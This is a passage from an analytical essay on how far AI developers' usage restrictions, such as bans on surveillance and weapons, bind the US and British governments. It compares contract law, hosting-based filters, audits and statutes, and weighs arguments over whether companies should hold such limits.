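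This power covers only information used in producing articles for the armed forces. A minister might use it to let a drone manufacturer ignore a developer's ban on weapons design, if a court accepted that the model was a "technique" used in production. Sorting phone records does not produce an article, so the Act probably would not override a ban on surveillance. The Act also does not override restrictions in an agreement if a government department is a party to it. A developer selling through a British contractor should therefore have both the contractor and the department sign the usage restrictions.

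Even then, the department might argue that the restriction does not bind it. In *The Amphitrite* (1921), British officials had promised the owners of a Swedish ship that it could leave port if it carried approved cargo, then refused to let it go. The judge denied compensation because the government could not use a contract to limit its future freedom of action in matters that "concern the welfare of the State". He excluded commercial contracts from this rule. A developer would probably be right to say that a software license is commercial, but the exception covers a promise about intelligence work less clearly than a promise about price.

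Britain also has no constitutional guarantee of compensation that binds Parliament. In *Burmah Oil v. Lord Advocate* (1964), the House of Lords ruled that the government owed compensation for oil installations that British forces had destroyed to keep them from the Japanese. Parliament passed a law the next year retrospectively canceling the claim. Human rights law now protects property, but British courts cannot strike down an act of Parliament for violating it.

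### One usage policy, three governments

Suppose a federal agency, a state agency and a British department each hold a copy of the same weights. Each has signed a license that forbids mass surveillance, and each ignores the ban. The copyright rows of the table assume that copyright protects the weights and that the ban is a license condition.

| Developer's claim | US federal agency | US state agency | British department |
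|---|---|---|---|
| Stop the use of a patented method | No | Possible against an official | No |
| Payment for that use | Reasonable compensation | Often none | Agreed or set by a court |
| Stop copying that breaks the license | No | Possible against an official | Declaration only |
| Payment for that copying | Reasonable compensation | Often none | Damages |
| Order enforcing a purely contractual ban | Very unlikely | Not in federal court | Declaration only |
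| Damages for breaking that ban | Claims court | Depends on state law | Ordinary courts |

A federal agency can protect a contractor that runs the model for it from both patent and copyright claims. A British department can protect its contractor from patent claims but generally not from copyright claims, and a US state has no comparable power over either. A developer worried about surveillance by a state or British agency may therefore be most likely to win an injunction by suing the company that runs the servers.

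## Safety commitments that depend on contract

A developer can limit what a government does with its model by getting a legal promise, hosting the model and monitoring its use, training the model to refuse, or declining to sell. Published policies mix these methods, so the wording of a prohibition rarely shows whether anything would stop an agency that ignored it.

### What the developers promise

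Anthropic's *Usage Policy* forbids customers from developing weapons or the software that aims and fires them. It also forbids tracking people without their consent, including "through analysis of previously collected data", and gives battlefield management and predictive policing as examples. The current version took effect on November 12, 2026, according to ConductAtlas, which tracks changes to such documents. Customers who buy Claude through a cloud company or reseller must follow the same rules.

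Anthropic can "tailor use restrictions" to a government customer's mission and legal authorities if it judges the remaining restrictions and safeguards adequate. The Pentagon had tailored terms, so the two disputed prohibitions depended on a negotiated contract. For ordinary customers, Anthropic monitors use, blocks some outputs and can suspend an account. It could do none of this with the models it delivered to the Pentagon.

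OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since November 20, ban the development, purchase and use of weapons. National security, intelligence and law enforcement work needs the company's "review and approval", so OpenAI declines to sell for these purposes until it has approved the specific partner and use. It also reserves the right to withhold access when it reasonably believes this will protect its service, its users or anyone else.

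In July 2026 OpenAI published the principles it applies to such requests. It will not support mass domestic surveillance, high-stakes decisions without appropriate human judgment, or attempts to evade legal oversight. The definitions are looser than the headings suggest. In the surveillance section, OpenAI mainly rejects "unauthorized or unconstrained" monitoring, so it might accept a program that a statute authorizes and limits. The principles do not rule out targeting, and they do not require a human decision on each action a weapon takes.

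OpenAI's *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026) applies these principles to its existing Pentagon work. But a statement that OpenAI published in July cannot add to what the Pentagon promised in February. OpenAI can also rewrite its policies. Klyman cites reports that OpenAI deleted a ban on "military and warfare" uses in January 2024. In the changelog of its current policies, OpenAI describes that month's revision as making the policies "clearer".

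Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) forbids tracking or monitoring people without their consent. It bans inciting violence but does not mention weapons. Google may make exceptions where "substantial benefits to the public" outweigh the harm, a test that most defense agencies would say they meet. According to a Google help page on the policy, the company looks for violations with automated systems and human reviewers. Google Cloud may keep suspicious prompts for up to 30 days, and its acceptable use policy allows it to suspend or terminate service.

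Google's agreement with the Pentagon is weaker. Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) reports that it permits "all lawful use" of the Gemini model, including on classified systems. According to PYMNTS, the parties agree that the system "should not" serve domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons, a limit qualified by the words "without appropriate human oversight and control". Contracts usually create duties with "shall", as OpenAI's March language does, while "should" reads more like advice. The phrase about human oversight may also apply to surveillance, in which case the agreement would allow mass surveillance with a human supervisor.

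Google must also help change its safety filters when the government asks. Tom's Hardware quotes a clause that denies Google any right to "veto lawful government operational decision-making". Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, called the limits "aspirational language with no legal restrictions" in a post quoted by Axios, and the reported wording largely supports him.

Google's firmest limit was its withdrawal from a $100 million Pentagon challenge to build voice-controlled drone swarms. It withdrew in February 2026 after an internal ethics review, according to Tom's Hardware. The Pentagon still signed the classified agreement with Google two months later. This suggests that the Pentagon will tolerate a supplier that turns down one project more readily than one that insists on a limit across all projects.

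Google also releases some models whose weights anyone can download, including a set for health care. The *Health AI Developer Foundations Prohibited Use Policy* bans tracking people without their consent and circumventing safety filters, and it extends at least the second ban to modified versions. But Google cannot monitor how people use the models on their own machines or take back weights they have downloaded.

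Klyman found in 2024 that developers of open-weight models listed an average of 24.5 prohibited uses, compared with 20 for developers of closed models. One explanation he offers is that a developer gives up little by publishing a long list it cannot enforce. He still expects private companies to comply because they worry about legal risk. A federal agency has less reason to worry, since it would usually owe only money.

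| Commitment | What it rests on |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's two prohibitions in its Pentagon agreement | Legal promise |
| Anthropic's power to suspend ordinary accounts | Hosting and monitoring |
| OpenAI's approval requirement for national security work | Declining to sell |
| OpenAI's filters on its Pentagon service | Hosting and monitoring |
| OpenAI's refusal to supply the Pentagon with models that lack safety training | Trained refusals |
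| Google's wording on surveillance and weapons in its Pentagon agreement | Legal promise, if "should not" creates a duty |
| Google's withdrawal from the drone challenge | Declining to sell |
| Google's limits on its downloadable health models | Legal promise in a license |

### How each kind of limit fares against a government

A government that wants to use a model in a way its contract forbids can breach the contract, take the model's weights, compel the developer to supply the model, or exclude the developer and buy from someone else.

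| | Government breaks the term | Government takes the weights | Government compels service | Government excludes the supplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal promise | Usually money, seldom an order to stop | No contract claim if the agency signed nothing | Government may argue that it can strike out the term | The term may be the reason for exclusion |
| Hosting and monitoring | Developer can block the request or close the account | No control over the copy | Government may order filters switched off | No traffic left to monitor |
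| Trained refusals | Model may refuse, but not reliably | Last until someone retrains the model | Developer has a good argument against forced retraining | Refusals may count as a security risk |
| Declining to sell | No term to break | Does not prevent a seizure | The main target of a compulsory order | Developer may also lose sales to contractors |

Declining to sell to an agency prevents it from misusing the model only if the developer controls every route to the model. An agency might reach the model through a contractor's product, and the developer of an open-weight model gave up that control when it published the weights.

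Hosting is the safeguard that seizure defeats most completely, but only for the version the government takes. The developer still controls its next model. Trained refusals stay in the weights when a model is moved to a classified network, and they work there without the developer's help, but the government's engineers can easily remove them.

If the Pentagon stops using Claude, it cannot use Claude for mass surveillance, so Anthropic has kept its promise about its own product. But the Pentagon can still carry out the surveillance with another company's model. This result may satisfy a developer that wants only to avoid taking part, but a developer that wants to prevent the surveillance has failed and has also lost whatever influence it had as a supplier.

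### Technical control and the risk it creates

Technical control protects against a breach better than a contract does, mainly because it shifts the burden of acting from the developer to the agency. Under a purely contractual limit, the forbidden use goes ahead unless the developer discovers it, proves it and persuades a court to intervene. If the developer runs a filter, the request fails unless the agency gets the filter changed. The developer does not need to prove damages or seek an order that a judge probably cannot grant.

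In February 2026, OpenAI said that its agreement with the Pentagon had more guardrails than Anthropic's. It argued that other developers had removed safeguards for national security customers and relied mainly on usage policies. OpenAI said that it could "independently verify" that the Pentagon respected its limits because it would host the models and update its own classifiers, which are programs that sort requests into permitted and forbidden ones. OpenAI was better placed to enforce its limits, because Anthropic could not see or block what the Pentagon did with a delivered model.

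Verification is harder than OpenAI's statement implies. Suppose an analyst uploads a file of phone locations and asks which phones were near a city square on Saturday afternoon. The analyst might be looking for a missing soldier or identifying protesters. The data and the question are the same in both cases, so a classifier given only the request cannot distinguish them. An analyst could also divide a forbidden project into smaller tasks that each look harmless.

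Another problem is that when violations are rare, even a filter that is very accurate by ordinary standards can block more lawful requests than forbidden ones. Suppose a military service receives 100,000 requests a day, of which 10 are forbidden. A filter that catches 90 percent of the forbidden requests and wrongly blocks 0.1 percent of the lawful ones would stop 9 forbidden requests and about 100 lawful ones, so more than nine in ten of its refusals would be mistakes. Some of those mistakes could delay a medical evacuation or a warning of an attack.

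The Pentagon therefore has a real security interest in who controls the filter, much like the concern about Anthropic's training of Claude that the D.C. Circuit accepted. A safeguard that is more effective at stopping officials from breaking the rules can also interfere more with officials who are following them.

Developers can reduce this conflict by matching the safeguard to the task. A filter could block requests to build files on Americans, where an hour's delay rarely matters, but only record suspicious requests during combat for later review. Recording gives up the main advantage of technical control, which is stopping a forbidden use before it happens. Google's agreement goes further by letting the government ask for changes to the filters. If Google has no right to refuse, the filter enforces the limit only as long as the government wants it to.

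### Ways to strengthen the limits

With agreed damages, the developer would not have to prove its loss, but it would still have to prove that the forbidden use took place. The contract could instead require payment for a breach that is easier to check, such as an agency's failure to keep usage logs. But a missing log causes the developer little obvious loss, so the government would have a stronger argument that the payment is an unenforceable penalty.

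A right to suspend service lets the developer act while a breach is happening. OpenAI says it may narrow, suspend or end a partnership over "sustained or systemic misalignment", wording that may not cover a single serious breach. Closing the whole service would cut off users who had followed the rules, and a company would hesitate to do that to a major customer. A narrower clause could let the developer suspend service to one office after notifying a senior official, with an exception when lives are at immediate risk.

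The emergency exception would be the weak point, because the government would usually decide what counts as an emergency. But without that exception, the Pentagon could reasonably refuse to depend on the model at all. A suspension clause also would not settle whether the government could use the Defense Production Act to order the developer to resume service.

An auditor with a security clearance could check compliance without showing classified prompts to the developer. The contract could require the agency to preserve its logs and let the auditor examine a sample, and it could allow the auditor to tell the developer only the number and kinds of violations. The developer could then decide whether to suspend service or bring a claim.

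The sample would have to be large or well chosen. If 100 of a million requests were forbidden, a random sample of 1,000 would have only about a 10 percent chance of including even one:

chance of finding a violation ≈ 1 − (1 − 0.0001)^1,000 ≈ 0.095

A 95 percent chance would require a sample of about 30,000. An automated classifier could pick out the most suspicious requests for the auditor to read, though it would miss violations that look like ordinary work.

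Keeping the auditor independent is harder. The government grants security clearances and can withdraw them, so an auditor who embarrassed an agency might lose access. In its principles, OpenAI favors oversight by government officials with the right authority and access, supplemented where necessary by audit logs and automated tools. It does not promise an outside auditor in those principles or in the contract language it has published. An agency's inspector general might be a workable compromise, but would check for violations of law and might have little interest in a supplier's additional limits.

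A developer that keeps a model's weights on servers it controls also keeps its filters, its logs and its ability to cut off access. This arrangement rules out some military uses, because a drone that loses its connection cannot use a model running in a data center. That limit helps a developer that opposes autonomous weapons, but it is a serious problem for a customer that expects an enemy to jam its communications.

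The government can respond by choosing a model whose weights it can hold itself. Grogan (2026), in *The End of the Foundation Model Era*, argues that open weights suit a government that wants control, because no supplier can withdraw them or change the terms of access. The best open models are still some months behind the leading closed ones, so Grogan's claim that they have reached frontier performance is too strong, but many surveillance tasks do not need the newest model. A developer's control over its own servers therefore limits the government only to the extent that the alternatives are worse.

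A statute that forbids the use itself would bind the agencies it covers, whichever model they used. An official who ordered prohibited surveillance would exceed their legal authority, which gives a court a basis for an injunction that a breach of contract does not. OpenAI says it supports legislation on domestic surveillance, autonomous weapons and other high-risk military uses.

Agencies can still interpret a statute broadly. ACLU and CDT's *Unopposed Motion* (2026), which the two civil liberties groups filed with a brief in the Washington case, gives a well-known example. After the September 11, 2001 attacks, Congress let the government obtain business records "relevant" to foreign intelligence investigations. The National Security Agency relied on this word to collect records of nearly every American phone call for almost a decade, and the public learned of this interpretation only when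 Edward Snowden revealed it. A ban on AI surveillance would need precise definitions and mandatory logs that someone outside the agency can read. Congress would also have to pass the ban, and could later repeal it.

### Should a company hold such a limit?

Thayer accepts that a company may criticize the government and decline its business. He objects to a supplier that becomes embedded in military systems "while reserving a private veto over lawful operations". He argues that officials who answer to the president and the public, rather than profit-seeking companies, should set the terms of war. Voters, who can remove a president, have no say in who runs Anthropic.

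OpenAI partly agrees. In its principles, the company describes itself as unelected and says that democratic institutions should decide how governments use AI. It also lists uses that it will not support. These positions are compatible, because a company can refuse to supply technology for a use without deciding whether the government may pursue that use.

Defenders of usage limits start from a seller's ordinary freedom to set terms. TechNet's *Consent Amici Curiae Brief of Industry Trade Associations in Support of Petitioner* (2026), which four technology groups filed for Anthropic, points out that Congress has told agencies since 1994 to buy commercial products where practicable. Such purchases traditionally rely on commercial terms. On this view, the Pentagon turned a contract dispute into a national security finding. The brief is right that restrictive terms are normal, but a ban on targeting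 affects military decisions in a way that a limit on the number of users does not. The seller's freedom is a good reason not to punish a refusal, but it does not show that the government should accept the terms.

The second defense is that "lawful" covers many practices that lawmakers never considered. The Stored Communications Act of 1986 requires agencies to get a warrant, court order or subpoena before demanding certain data from communications companies. The ACLU and CDT explain that the Act does not stop agencies from buying similar data from brokers. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court required a warrant for seven days of a person's past phone locations, but the Defense Intelligence Agency reads the decision as not covering purchases.

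AI makes these gaps more important. A purchased set of phone locations may contain no names, and matching the phones to people once took analysts a long time. A model can combine the locations with social media posts and browsing records for thousands of people at once. The law that permitted the purchase may have implicitly depended on how much work it took to learn anything from the data.

Thayer could reply that Congress should update outdated law, and that its failure to do so does not give the decision to a company. That is a fair point about who should write the permanent rule, but a weaker argument against a temporary private limit, because the surveillance may be hard to undo by the time Congress votes. The customer also knows about the company's limit and can reject it, a check that an agency's secret interpretation of a statute often lacks.

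Wang (2026), in *Final Authority in AI Governance*, gives a different reason to leave the decision with the customer: developers should control dangerous capabilities, but the organization that authorizes a particular action and bears its consequences should have final authority over it. Otherwise the developer has "authority without consequence". The argument concerns businesses, and it fits a bank that must answer to its customers and regulators, but it fits secret surveillance poorly because the people whose records an agency searches bear most of the consequences and may never learn of the search. Wang's principle would support giving more authority to courts and independent inspectors, which neither the Pentagon's terms nor a developer's policy does.

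The third defense is that the government can buy elsewhere. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon accepted terms similar to Google's. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said that avoiding dependence on one supplier is a priority, according to Tom's Hardware. With this many sellers, one company's refusal does little to stop the government.

However, changing suppliers takes time. TechNet says that contractors use Claude to write and test code throughout their products and often cannot tell which lines it helped produce. The groups offered this as evidence that the exclusion caused harm, but it also supports Thayer's concern about embedded suppliers. A commander who discovers a usage limit during an operation cannot switch models immediately. The objection to a private veto is therefore stronger against limits that a supplier adds or reinterprets after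 the military depends on it than against limits that both sides agreed to before the purchase.

The case for relying on private limits is also weaker when other suppliers are available. If the Pentagon can easily buy an unrestricted model, Anthropic's refusal neither threatens democratic control nor protects anyone from surveillance. If every capable developer refused, the limit would protect people, but Thayer's complaint about unelected companies would be much stronger. Amodei offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier, which answered most of the concern about operational disruption but also meant accepting that the Pentagon might use someone else's model for the forbidden purposes.
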